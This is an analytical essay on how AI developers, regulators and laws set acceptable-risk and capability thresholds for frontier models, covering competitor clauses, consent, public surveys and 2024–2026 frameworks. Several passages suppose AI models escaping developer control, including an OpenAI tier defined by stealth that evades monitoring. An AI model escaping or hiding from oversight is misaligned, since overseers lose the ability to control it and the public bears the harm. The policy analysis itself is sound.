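| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The table contains no commitment to delay if Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless, the situation that worries the company most. Doubt used to trigger stronger safeguards, but now a commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell.

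### The case for taking rivals into account

Safeguards against misuse prevent little harm if attackers can easily use another model. Suppose 100 attackers want help from AI. Sixty start with a popular model whose safeguards stop 90% of them, and the other 40 use an equally capable rival model with no safeguards. The safeguards stop 54 attackers, but if all 54 switch to the rival, all 100 still get help. The developer has paid for the safeguards and inconvenienced legitimate users without reducing the number of attacks.

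Anthropic argues that a careful developer that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, so pausing could increase the total risk. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Later that year, both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back without waiting for every competitor to do the same. These decisions show that restraint is possible despite competition, at least for a short time, but not that either company could sustain a pause of several years.

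### The case against

The argument about attackers depends on all of them switching. If only half of the 54 switched, the popular model's safeguards would keep 27 people from getting help, and removing the safeguards would raise the number who got help from 73 to 100. Williams and colleagues suggest that attackers might not switch because they don't know that the rival model can help them, or because they find it harder to use, especially if they have to run it on their own computers. An attacker might also achieve more with two models than with either alone, so a second unprotected model could add to the danger even if everyone already had the first.

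Switching matters less for other kinds of harm. If a model gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever a rival's model does. Loss of control can also happen separately at each company. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues also warn that escaped models might make one another more dangerous. OpenAI's clause covers all its tracked fields, including AI self-improvement, to which this objection especially applies.

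A company would also have trouble confirming that a rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Anthropic could not tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would usually know less about a competitor's model. Developers may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some safeguards secret. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models. Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can test them, but attackers may find them the hardest to switch to.

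The deeper problem is that each developer can cite the others' risk to justify its own. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one company's share of the total risk can't be very small. A commenter disputes this with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. With two developers, the probability of a catastrophe is 96%, and adding the third raises it only to 99.2%.

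The commenter's arithmetic is right, but a small added risk is a poor excuse. Each of the three developers could say that it added only 3.2 percentage points to the risk, even though together they made a catastrophe almost certain. If each had a 1% chance of causing one, each would add about a third of the total risk. The higher the combined risk, the smaller a company's share looks when it is measured as an addition to the others' risk.

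Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that weakened its safeguards because a rival had none could be in a worse position than one that never had any, because it would struggle to claim it had not foreseen the risk.

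## Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

A company that chooses a baseline or a limit chooses it for everyone its models could harm, and most of those people have no say. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough, because frontier AI poses "risks to all of us". They point out that food and drug manufacturers don't have the final word on whether their own products are safe.

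The people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it, and no public body has approved it on their behalf. The developer also keeps much of the gain from a successful release, while strangers bear much of the loss if it causes harm. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could earn $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion and the release looks profitable. Even if users gained another $1 billion, society would be $2 billion worse off on average.

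Ordinary business risk management may not adequately protect the public. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard technique called risk-bearing capacity, in which an organisation works out how much risk it can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. This protects the public only to the extent that harm to the public would also hurt the organisation.

### Consent

In medical research, doctors can ask each patient to accept the risk of a new treatment, but an AI developer cannot ask everyone who might catch an engineered virus made with its model's help. If everyone put at risk had a veto, nobody could release a model or do ordinary things that endanger others, such as driving.

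The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tries to solve this problem in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He holds that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but accepts that this right must sometimes be overridden. In his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each also benefits from being allowed to drive.

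This test is stricter than adding up everyone's gains and losses. If a model saved 1,000 lives in one country and caused 500 deaths in another, the total would favour releasing it, but Hansson would also ask what people in the second country got in return.

AI companies could answer that nearly everyone will benefit from new medicines and cheaper services, including people who never use a chatbot. The argument is serious, but it depends on the benefits reaching the people at risk. The risks are also much less mutual than those drivers impose on each other. A farmer who can't afford the latest model is exposed to its dangers but does nothing to endanger its developer.

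### Chosen and imposed risks

People seem to tolerate much more risk when they choose it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates from voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, with those from things people can hardly avoid, such as electric power. He concluded that the public accepts roughly a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.

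An AI developer could use this distinction to set different limits for users and bystanders. A user who lets an AI agent manage her files has chosen to risk losing them, whereas bystanders caught in an epidemic have not chosen that risk. The British limits described earlier make a similar distinction, but the upper limit for workers is only ten times the limit for the public.

Starr's method assumes that people accept the risks they currently live with. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought existing risks were too high, which suggests that people may put up with a risk without accepting it. They were willing to accept more risk from more beneficial activities.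 Their answers also depended on qualities such as how familiar a risk was and how much people dreaded it.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the study can't provide a figure for AI. But it suggests that a limit taken from a familiar technology could be too loose for an unfamiliar and frightening one.

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and his co-authors argued that people accept options, not risks in isolation. A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster might be acceptable if the only alternative were to give up a valuable model. It would be much harder to accept if a cheap filter could reduce it to 1 in 100,000. A fixed limit can therefore rule out the worst options, but meeting it doesn't show that a company chose the best one available.

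### How public bodies have justified their limits

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators mainly set limits by studying the risks people already take, weighing costs against benefits, or copying limits from other industries. Most appear to have copied. Copying is convenient, but it applies one group's decision to people who had no part in it.

The American nuclear safety goals involved more public discussion. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it was prepared to state its safety philosophy openly, including how it weighed safety against cost. According to its 1986 policy statement, the commission held two public workshops in 1981, then collected comments and held four public meetings in 1982.

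The consultation gave people a specific proposal to debate, a 0.1% limit on added deaths. Industry commenters asked for a limit ten times looser and did not get it, and anyone could see both the request and the outcome.

The people living near reactors still had no veto, and a few workshops could not represent everyone. The Commission had its authority mainly because Congress had created it, the president appointed its members with the Senate's approval, and Congress could change the law if it disagreed with the result.

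Britain also combined official judgment with public debate. Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could discuss them. The Executive published a document setting out these levels in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

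AI companies have done much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no evidence in OpenAI's policy that the company had asked the public what risks people would accept, or had asked regulators specifically about acceptable risk. It also found no explanation of how OpenAI's approach compared with norms in other industries. A company could copy the Commission's procedure by publishing a draft limit, inviting objections and answering them, but it would still lack the Commission's legal authority.

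### Replies on behalf of developers

Even a developer that states no limit accepts some risk on other people's behalf when it releases a model. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon with the model's help. Withholding a model also affects people without their consent, since some might have benefited from it. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't follow that the developer should.

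Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and weaknesses in society's defences. So even if regulators know too little about AI, as another reply holds, a company working alone would also lack important information.

A regulator can decide how many deaths the public should have to risk without understanding a model's inner workings. It needs that expertise, or access to people who have it, to check whether a company has met the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that checking would take considerable effort, because regulators would have to examine each company's estimates and might need to make their own. This is a strong argument against relying on a numerical limit before a regulator has enough staff, but a much weaker one for letting companies choose the limit.

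Until a public body sets a limit on risk, a company can reasonably argue that publishing its own limit is better than hiding it, because outsiders can at least dispute a published one. But the company can ignore their objections unless customers, employees or legislators take them up. An industry body wouldn't fully solve this problem. Newman and colleagues say cross-industry initiatives are not necessarily independent, because leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

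### Whether a number disguises a value judgment

Critics of numerical limits worry that a figure such as 1 in 10,000 makes a moral choice look like a scientific result. Existing limits vary more than science alone can explain, which gives these critics some support. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference.

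The calculation behind a limit can also contain hidden judgments. Maritime regulators used figures from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to work out how much benefit to society would justify one death. They measured that benefit by airlines' revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. Revenue also gives more weight to what rich people want, since they can pay more.

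The same thing can happen with a limit in dollars. Suppose a developer counts only cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million of damage. An attack that took $5,000 each from 100,000 people would count, but one that took $500 each from 100,000 poorer people would not, even if it wiped out their savings.

These are good reasons to explain a number, but they don't show that describing the limit in words would be more honest. Someone who decides that a model gives "meaningful" help to terrorists makes a value judgment too, and readers are less likely to work out what it was. A developer could publish the reasons for its limit, say which harms it leaves out, and identify who chose it. It could also build fairness into the limit. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are especially vulnerable, as in schools and hospitals.

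Even if the risk limit were chosen democratically, companies would still have the incentive described earlier to underestimate risk, so their estimates would need separate scrutiny.

### What Australians say they would accept

In an Australian survey, researchers asked 933 people about the AI risks they would tolerate. The figures below come from *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, was one of the researchers.

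| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% expected this |
| A 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |
| A 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives | Half would refuse it |
| Technology companies can be trusted to ensure AI safety | 23% agreed |

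If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so chance alone could not explain the large majorities. The results suggest that many people would give up a lot to avoid a catastrophe, and that few would trust companies to decide for them.

It would be difficult to turn these answers into a limit, though. Since 94% expected aviation-level safety and only half refused the 1% risk, at least 44% expected that level of safety but did not refuse the risk. The two standards are far apart. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, so a 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would be 300,000 times as dangerous. The 1% question described enormous benefits in return for the risk, which may explain the difference and would fit what Fischhoff and colleagues found in 1978.

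The "4,000 times" in Noetel's title is less informative. It compares aviation, which he says causes about 150 deaths a year, with experts' estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. If it is a multiple of annual deaths, it implies an average of 600,000 deaths a year from AI, almost all of them from a small chance of an enormous disaster. The figure is only as reliable as the experts' estimates, which vary widely. The respondents' answers about how much risk they would accept don't depend on this figure.

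Public opinion can also change. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025, so respondents answered before the break-ins by AI models in 2026. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a separate poll in which 64% of Australians said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. That question did not measure how much risk people would tolerate, but the change suggests that a limit based on public opinion would need occasional review.

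### Proposals for a public limit

Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators set the limit on acceptable risk, partly because regulators have better incentives than companies to protect outsiders. Regulators already do this in aviation, where, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

A national regulator is a less natural choice for AI, since a model released in one country can cause harm in any other. An American regulator would answer to a government that represents about 4% of the world's population. It might also accept more risk to foreigners than those foreigners would, especially if its government wanted American companies to stay ahead of foreign competitors.

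Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds and check whether companies comply. They report that AI experts in one survey rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures for reducing the risks of general-purpose AI. Some of those experts added that thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties set them.

The Berkeley recommendations show that consulting a panel can change which harms a limit covers as well as how strict it is. The first draft, in November 2024, defined intolerable misuse mainly by what models could do. Raman and colleagues then held a workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and government, and collected comments by email. The final version also covered harms such as large-scale discrimination, partly because participants had stressed the cumulative effects of AI in important areas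 of life. But the participants were mostly specialists, and a different group might have chosen different harms.

A survey could include many more people, but somebody would have to decide how to combine their answers. The table shows an invented population whose members would accept very different yearly risks of catastrophe.

| Highest yearly risk a person would accept | Share of people |
|---|---|
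| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| None | 10% |

The limit would depend as much on the voting rule as on the public's opinions. A limit that needed majority support could be as high as 1 in 1,000, which 60% would accept. One that needed 90% support could be no higher than 1 in 10,000. If everyone had to agree, no risk would be allowed.

In a citizens' assembly, a smaller group chosen by lot would spend several days hearing evidence and questioning experts. Its members would have time to consider what a 1 in 10,000 chance means and what they would lose by refusing it. They would still need a government or company to act on their conclusions, and Ziosi and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem because organisations lack good ways to turn consultation into specific decisions about risk.

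An international agreement would come closest to covering everyone at risk. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds for frontier AI before the next summit, in Paris. In a January 2025 report, shortly before the Paris summit, the Future Society and its partners were still asking participants to supply concrete thresholds. Agreement is hard partly because countries accept very different levels of risk from ordinary industries. They might find it easier to agree on a loose maximum and let each country set a stricter one.

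These proposals could be combined. A citizens' assembly could advise on how much risk is tolerable, specialists could identify the harms to cover, and a regulator could set the limit and check companies' estimates. This would be slow, so companies would need provisional limits.

### Whether capability thresholds avoid the question

A company that sets only capability thresholds still decides how many deaths to risk, but it leaves that decision unstated. In the earlier example of a High biological capability, one expert expected an additional mass attack every 800 years and the other expected one every 8 years. A member of the public might accept the first risk and refuse the second, but she can't tell from the threshold's wording which one the company has in mind.

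Who sets a threshold matters less when it only triggers extra precautions. People who disagree about the danger can all support an inexpensive filter, and the filter exposes nobody to more risk. But a company also uses its thresholds to decide what it may release without those precautions. A model just below the threshold can still put people at risk, and those people have as much reason to ask for a say as they would if the company had set a numerical limit on risk.

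A company could publish a rough range for the risk it thinks each threshold allows, so that a regulator or citizens' assembly could judge whether that risk is acceptable. Suppose the company believed that a model just below its biological threshold would add between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a mass attack. If the regulator or assembly decided that the upper figure was intolerable, the company would have to lower the threshold, add safeguards for models below it, or find evidence that the risk was smaller.

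## What frameworks, codes and laws say about thresholds, 2024 to 2026

Governments have asked AI companies to set and explain their own limits on how much risk they impose on the public, first through voluntary promises and later through a European code of practice and American state laws. American and European lawmakers haven't set such a limit themselves. The texts differ in what a threshold must measure and in whether a change in the likelihood of harm would change the company's decision.

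### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks. A footnote to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allowed them to base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people would use the model, or other relevant factors. The only condition was that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies also promised to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations.

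Companies promised to proceed with a model only if its residual risk would stay below the thresholds, and to abandon it if safeguards couldn't achieve this. This decision rule suits risk thresholds better than capability thresholds, because safeguards can bring a model's estimated risk below a limit but usually leave its capabilities unchanged.

Companies with capability thresholds therefore have to interpret the promise as applying to the standard of their safeguards. The remaining risk depends on that standard, and the commitments do not require companies to quantify that risk.

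### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for the large-scale harms such models could cause. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that signs it must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, both individually and overall.

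To do this, the company defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company may add propensities or risk estimates to the definition, but it can't use them alone. It can replace the tiers with another acceptance criterion only if tiers don't suit the risk, and never for the four risks that the Code singles out: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

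The Seoul commitments let companies choose between capability and risk thresholds, whereas the Code requires capability thresholds and makes risk thresholds optional. Under the Code, a company that wanted to limit the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing €500 million to 1% would still need capability tiers. The Code's approach is close to what Koessler and colleagues had proposed, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the Code.

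The company must also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but it can do so in words. Suppose its analysts think there is a 6% yearly chance that a model will lead to a cyberattack costing about €1 billion. Samwald and colleagues would allow the company to report this in any of three ways:

- as a single score, such as "moderate";
- as a pair of descriptions, such as "unlikely" and "high impact";
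- as a pair of ranges, such as 5–10% and €0.5–2 billion.

A reader could compare only the ranges with a 1% limit.

When it applies its tiers, the company has to include a safety margin for improvements in the model after testing, errors in the tests, and attackers getting round the safeguards. For example, suppose the second cyber tier starts at a score of 60% on some test. If new tools have typically raised scores by 8 points after release, and earlier tests understated scores by 5 points, the company could treat any model that scores above 47% as having reached the tier.

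Overall risk is harder to judge from capability tiers than from probabilities, because a second-tier cyber capability can't be added to a first-tier biological one. With probabilities, if a model adds a 0.5% yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack and a 0.3% yearly chance of a catastrophic epidemic, the added chance of at least one of them is no more than 0.8% a year.

Under the Code, a company that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict, withhold or recall the model as needed, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before release, the company must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its decision in detail, describes the safety margins, and identifies foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Code combines capability thresholds with a written argument about risk.

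It also requires the company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a probability distribution. People can check these forecasts fairly soon, so regulators could use them to learn whether a company tends to underestimate its own progress.

The Code lets each company choose the level of risk it will accept, but the company has to do so in advance. A company can later update its framework when it thinks this is appropriate, as long as it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. It could therefore loosen a tier shortly before a launch. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the protection when it says that choosing in advance stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release.

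### OpenAI's answer to the Code

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, a public summary of how it meets the Code, on 28 May 2026. The table compares the Code's main requirements for thresholds with what OpenAI does.

| The Code's requirement | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Estimate probability and severity | Does so for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still developing a method for manipulation |
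| Define measurable tiers based on capability | Has three tiers for each of the same three risks, but none for manipulation |
| Include a safety margin | Has treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out |
| Explain how it decides whether risk is acceptable | Considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards, without a numerical limit |

The cyber tiers show that probability estimates have little effect on the thresholds. The second and third tiers largely repeat the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the cyber tiers incorporate risk estimates, but their definitions contain no probabilities or amounts of damage. OpenAI also says it estimates systemic risks, where practicable, using tiers that "concretely describe things an AI system might be able to help someone do". Such an estimate mostly describes capability,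 so a model would stay in the same tier even if the number of criminals using AI doubled.

The framework also has gaps relative to the Code. The Code requires companies to define tiers for four risks, including manipulation, but OpenAI argues that monitoring a released model is a better way to deal with manipulation. The framework's highest cybersecurity tier is the third, and its description matches the Critical level that OpenAI's Astra model reached by September 2026. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so a scale for Astra would need a fourth. The AI Office has access to the unredacted framework, which may fill these gaps.

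One of OpenAI's tiers, the third for loss of control, depends on monitoring as well as on the model. A model reaches it if it is better than the most expert people at most complex projects, can work alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. Better monitoring could therefore move the same model down a tier. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but this one already includes part of the share of harm that safeguards stop (*s* in the formula for added risk).

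The framework's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion only determine which risks it covers. It could cover both a model with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of causing harm on that scale and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and it doesn't specify whether OpenAI could release either.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Meta and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks in April 2026. Meta published version 2 on 8 April, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is dated 17 April and was still the newest on its *Frontier Safety* page in late July.

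Google DeepMind has the decision rule closest to a risk threshold. When a model reaches one of the company's capability levels, Google DeepMind considers the safeguards adequate if they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" from release to an acceptable level. It also considers how often people try to misuse such models, and would require stronger safeguards if attempts were common. More attackers could therefore change its decision about a model even if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

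The rule doesn't set numbers for an acceptable increase in risk or for severe harm. The new tracked capability level for CBRN weapons covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", but the framework doesn't define the boundary between the two. Google DeepMind could turn its rule into a risk threshold by supplying both numbers, for example by allowing a release to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Instead, the company says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and that safeguards should balance safety with innovation.

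Meta previously assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under its new framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it assesses whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. This removes the weakness described earlier, because two equally dangerous models can both contribute substantially.

The new wording is harder to apply consistently because people can disagree about what counts as "substantial", just as they disagree about "meaningful" help. Two Meta executives make the judgment, rating the model's risk before safeguards as critical, high, or at most moderate. After adding safeguards, the company reassesses how much the model would still contribute. Meta considers severity when it chooses its scenarios, but its threshold concerns how much a model would help with an attack, not how likely anyone is to attempt one.

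### xAI's benchmark limits

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a different approach in 2025. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure.

These conditions are numerical, but neither is a risk threshold, because they are based on test answers rather than harm. In the electricity example, a model without safeguards added $300 million a year to the expected damage from 200 attempted attacks. If safeguards stopped 95% of the additional successful attacks, the model would add $15 million. If there were 4,000 attempts a year, the same safeguards would leave $300 million of added damage. The model's score on the restricted queries could be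 the same in both cases.

Even the 95% overstates the protection, because an attacker can try again. If each differently worded request had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who sent 20 versions would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). An answer rate also doesn't distinguish a useless answer from one that supplies the one step the attacker was missing. The MASK limit is even further from a measure of harm, since a lie about a film could count the same as a lie about disabling a security system.

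A benchmark limit can support a risk limit if someone shows how the score relates to harm. In a fictional example, SaferAI links a pair of thresholds, a Cybench score and a level of security, to a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage. xAI's 2025 conditions did not link scores to harm in this way.

Numerical conditions are at least easy to check. The LessWrong post criticises xAI for dismissing concerns about the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, by saying that few people would use it as a general assistant. The rule made no exception for coding models. The post calls the limits "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety, but critics would have found it harder to show that xAI had departed from a vaguer rule.

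In its framework dated 31 December, xAI (2025) still promised "quantitative thresholds". The replacement, which took effect on 30 June 2026, has no such thresholds in its sections on assessing and accepting risk. xAI (2026) says it estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, adds a safety margin and releases a model only if the risks are acceptable. Two sentences on how it judges residual risk are identical to sentences in the framework OpenAI published a month earlier. One refers to "risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but xAI, unlike OpenAI, doesn't describe those tiers in its sections on risk.

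xAI's new rule covers likelihood and severity, which its benchmark limits ignored. But outsiders have lost the figures that let them check whether the company was following its own rule.

### The Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published a framework in 2025 that uses red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines for early warnings. It divides each risk into three parts: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. The laboratory applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) to seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation and uncontrolled AI research. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026 under the same title.

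This division covers more of the formula for added risk than a capability threshold does, because the source of the threat affects the number of attempts, and the environment affects both the safeguards and the harm an attack could do. But testing a model mainly provides evidence about its capability. For the other two parts to affect the result as much, an assessor would need separate evidence about attackers and the places where people use the model.

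The division doesn't include a probability either, so two assessors could agree on the environment, the attackers and the capability and still disagree about whether an attack was likely enough to be intolerable.

### Harm figures in American laws and bills

American legislators have been more willing than most developers to state how much harm counts as catastrophic. Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* gives the figures in two 2025 state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In October 2026, Anthropic proposed similar figures to members of Congress in a draft federal bill.

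| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage | What the figures determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as a bill in September 2025 | 50 or more deaths | More than $1 billion | Which incidents a developer's safety measures must address |
| RAISE Act, as New York legislators passed it in June 2025 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | Which harms a developer's safety policy must aim to prevent |
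| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | When the government may block a model |

California has since enacted SB 53. New York changed the RAISE Act after the June vote, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

None of the three sets a numerical probability. The state bills use their figures to identify the harms that companies must plan for, much as OpenAI does in its governance framework. OpenAI's version covers "foreseeable and material" risks, which excludes far-fetched scenarios, but a company can't tell from that wording whether a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance is acceptable.

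Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the Californian bill was "untethered to measurable standards", according to Homeland Security News Wire. A limit on probability would have made the standard more precise, but companies would then have faced the problem of estimating how likely rare disasters are. Lekas also thought the bill too prescriptive, so his group might not have welcomed a numerical limit.

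### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale specified by its harm figures, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

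Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but no federal agency could suspend it on its own. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosures, audits and the reporting of critical incidents.

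This is closer to a risk threshold than the state bills are, because it combines a level of severity with a description of likelihood and attaches a consequence to both. But "imminent" is mainly about timing. In the earlier example of a High biological model, Expert B expected the model to cause an additional mass attack about once every eight years, which is roughly a 12% chance each year of an attack that kills thousands of people. That would far exceed a 1% yearly limit, yet a judge could reasonably find that no particular attack was imminent.

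The draft also limits the government's powers rather than the risk a developer may take. A model certain to contribute to an attack injuring 40 people and causing $900 million of damage would fall below both figures, so the government couldn't use this power against it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

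### Likelihood in the decision rule

Likelihood has become more prominent in companies' frameworks since 2024, though what companies say they assess has changed much more than how they make decisions. By mid-2026, OpenAI and xAI both said they estimated likelihood as well as severity, and Google DeepMind had included likelihood in its release rule. The European Code requires such estimates from every company that signs it.

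Suppose OpenAI estimated that a model had a 2% yearly chance of contributing to a cyberattack costing $1 billion, then raised the estimate to 4%. The model's tier would stay the same because its capabilities had not changed. OpenAI's leaders might decide that 4% was too high, but nothing in the published framework would require them to. At Google DeepMind, the higher estimate would be directly relevant to the release rule, but the company could still call the risk acceptable.

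With a numerical limit of 3%, either company would have to add safeguards or withhold the model in response to the same news. The release rules that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2026 contain no such limit. Neither does the third version of Anthropic's policy, nor any of the twelve earlier frameworks graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Severity is now specified more precisely, but mostly in definitions of which dangers a company must plan for.

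The European Code could lead to stricter practice without being amended, because it requires companies to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of estimating risk. If numerical simulations like SaferAI's became more reliable, the AI Office could ask a company why it had described a cyber risk as "moderate" instead of giving a number. The company could reply that the Code explicitly permits estimates in words, but it would still have to justify in its report on the model why a moderate risk was acceptable.
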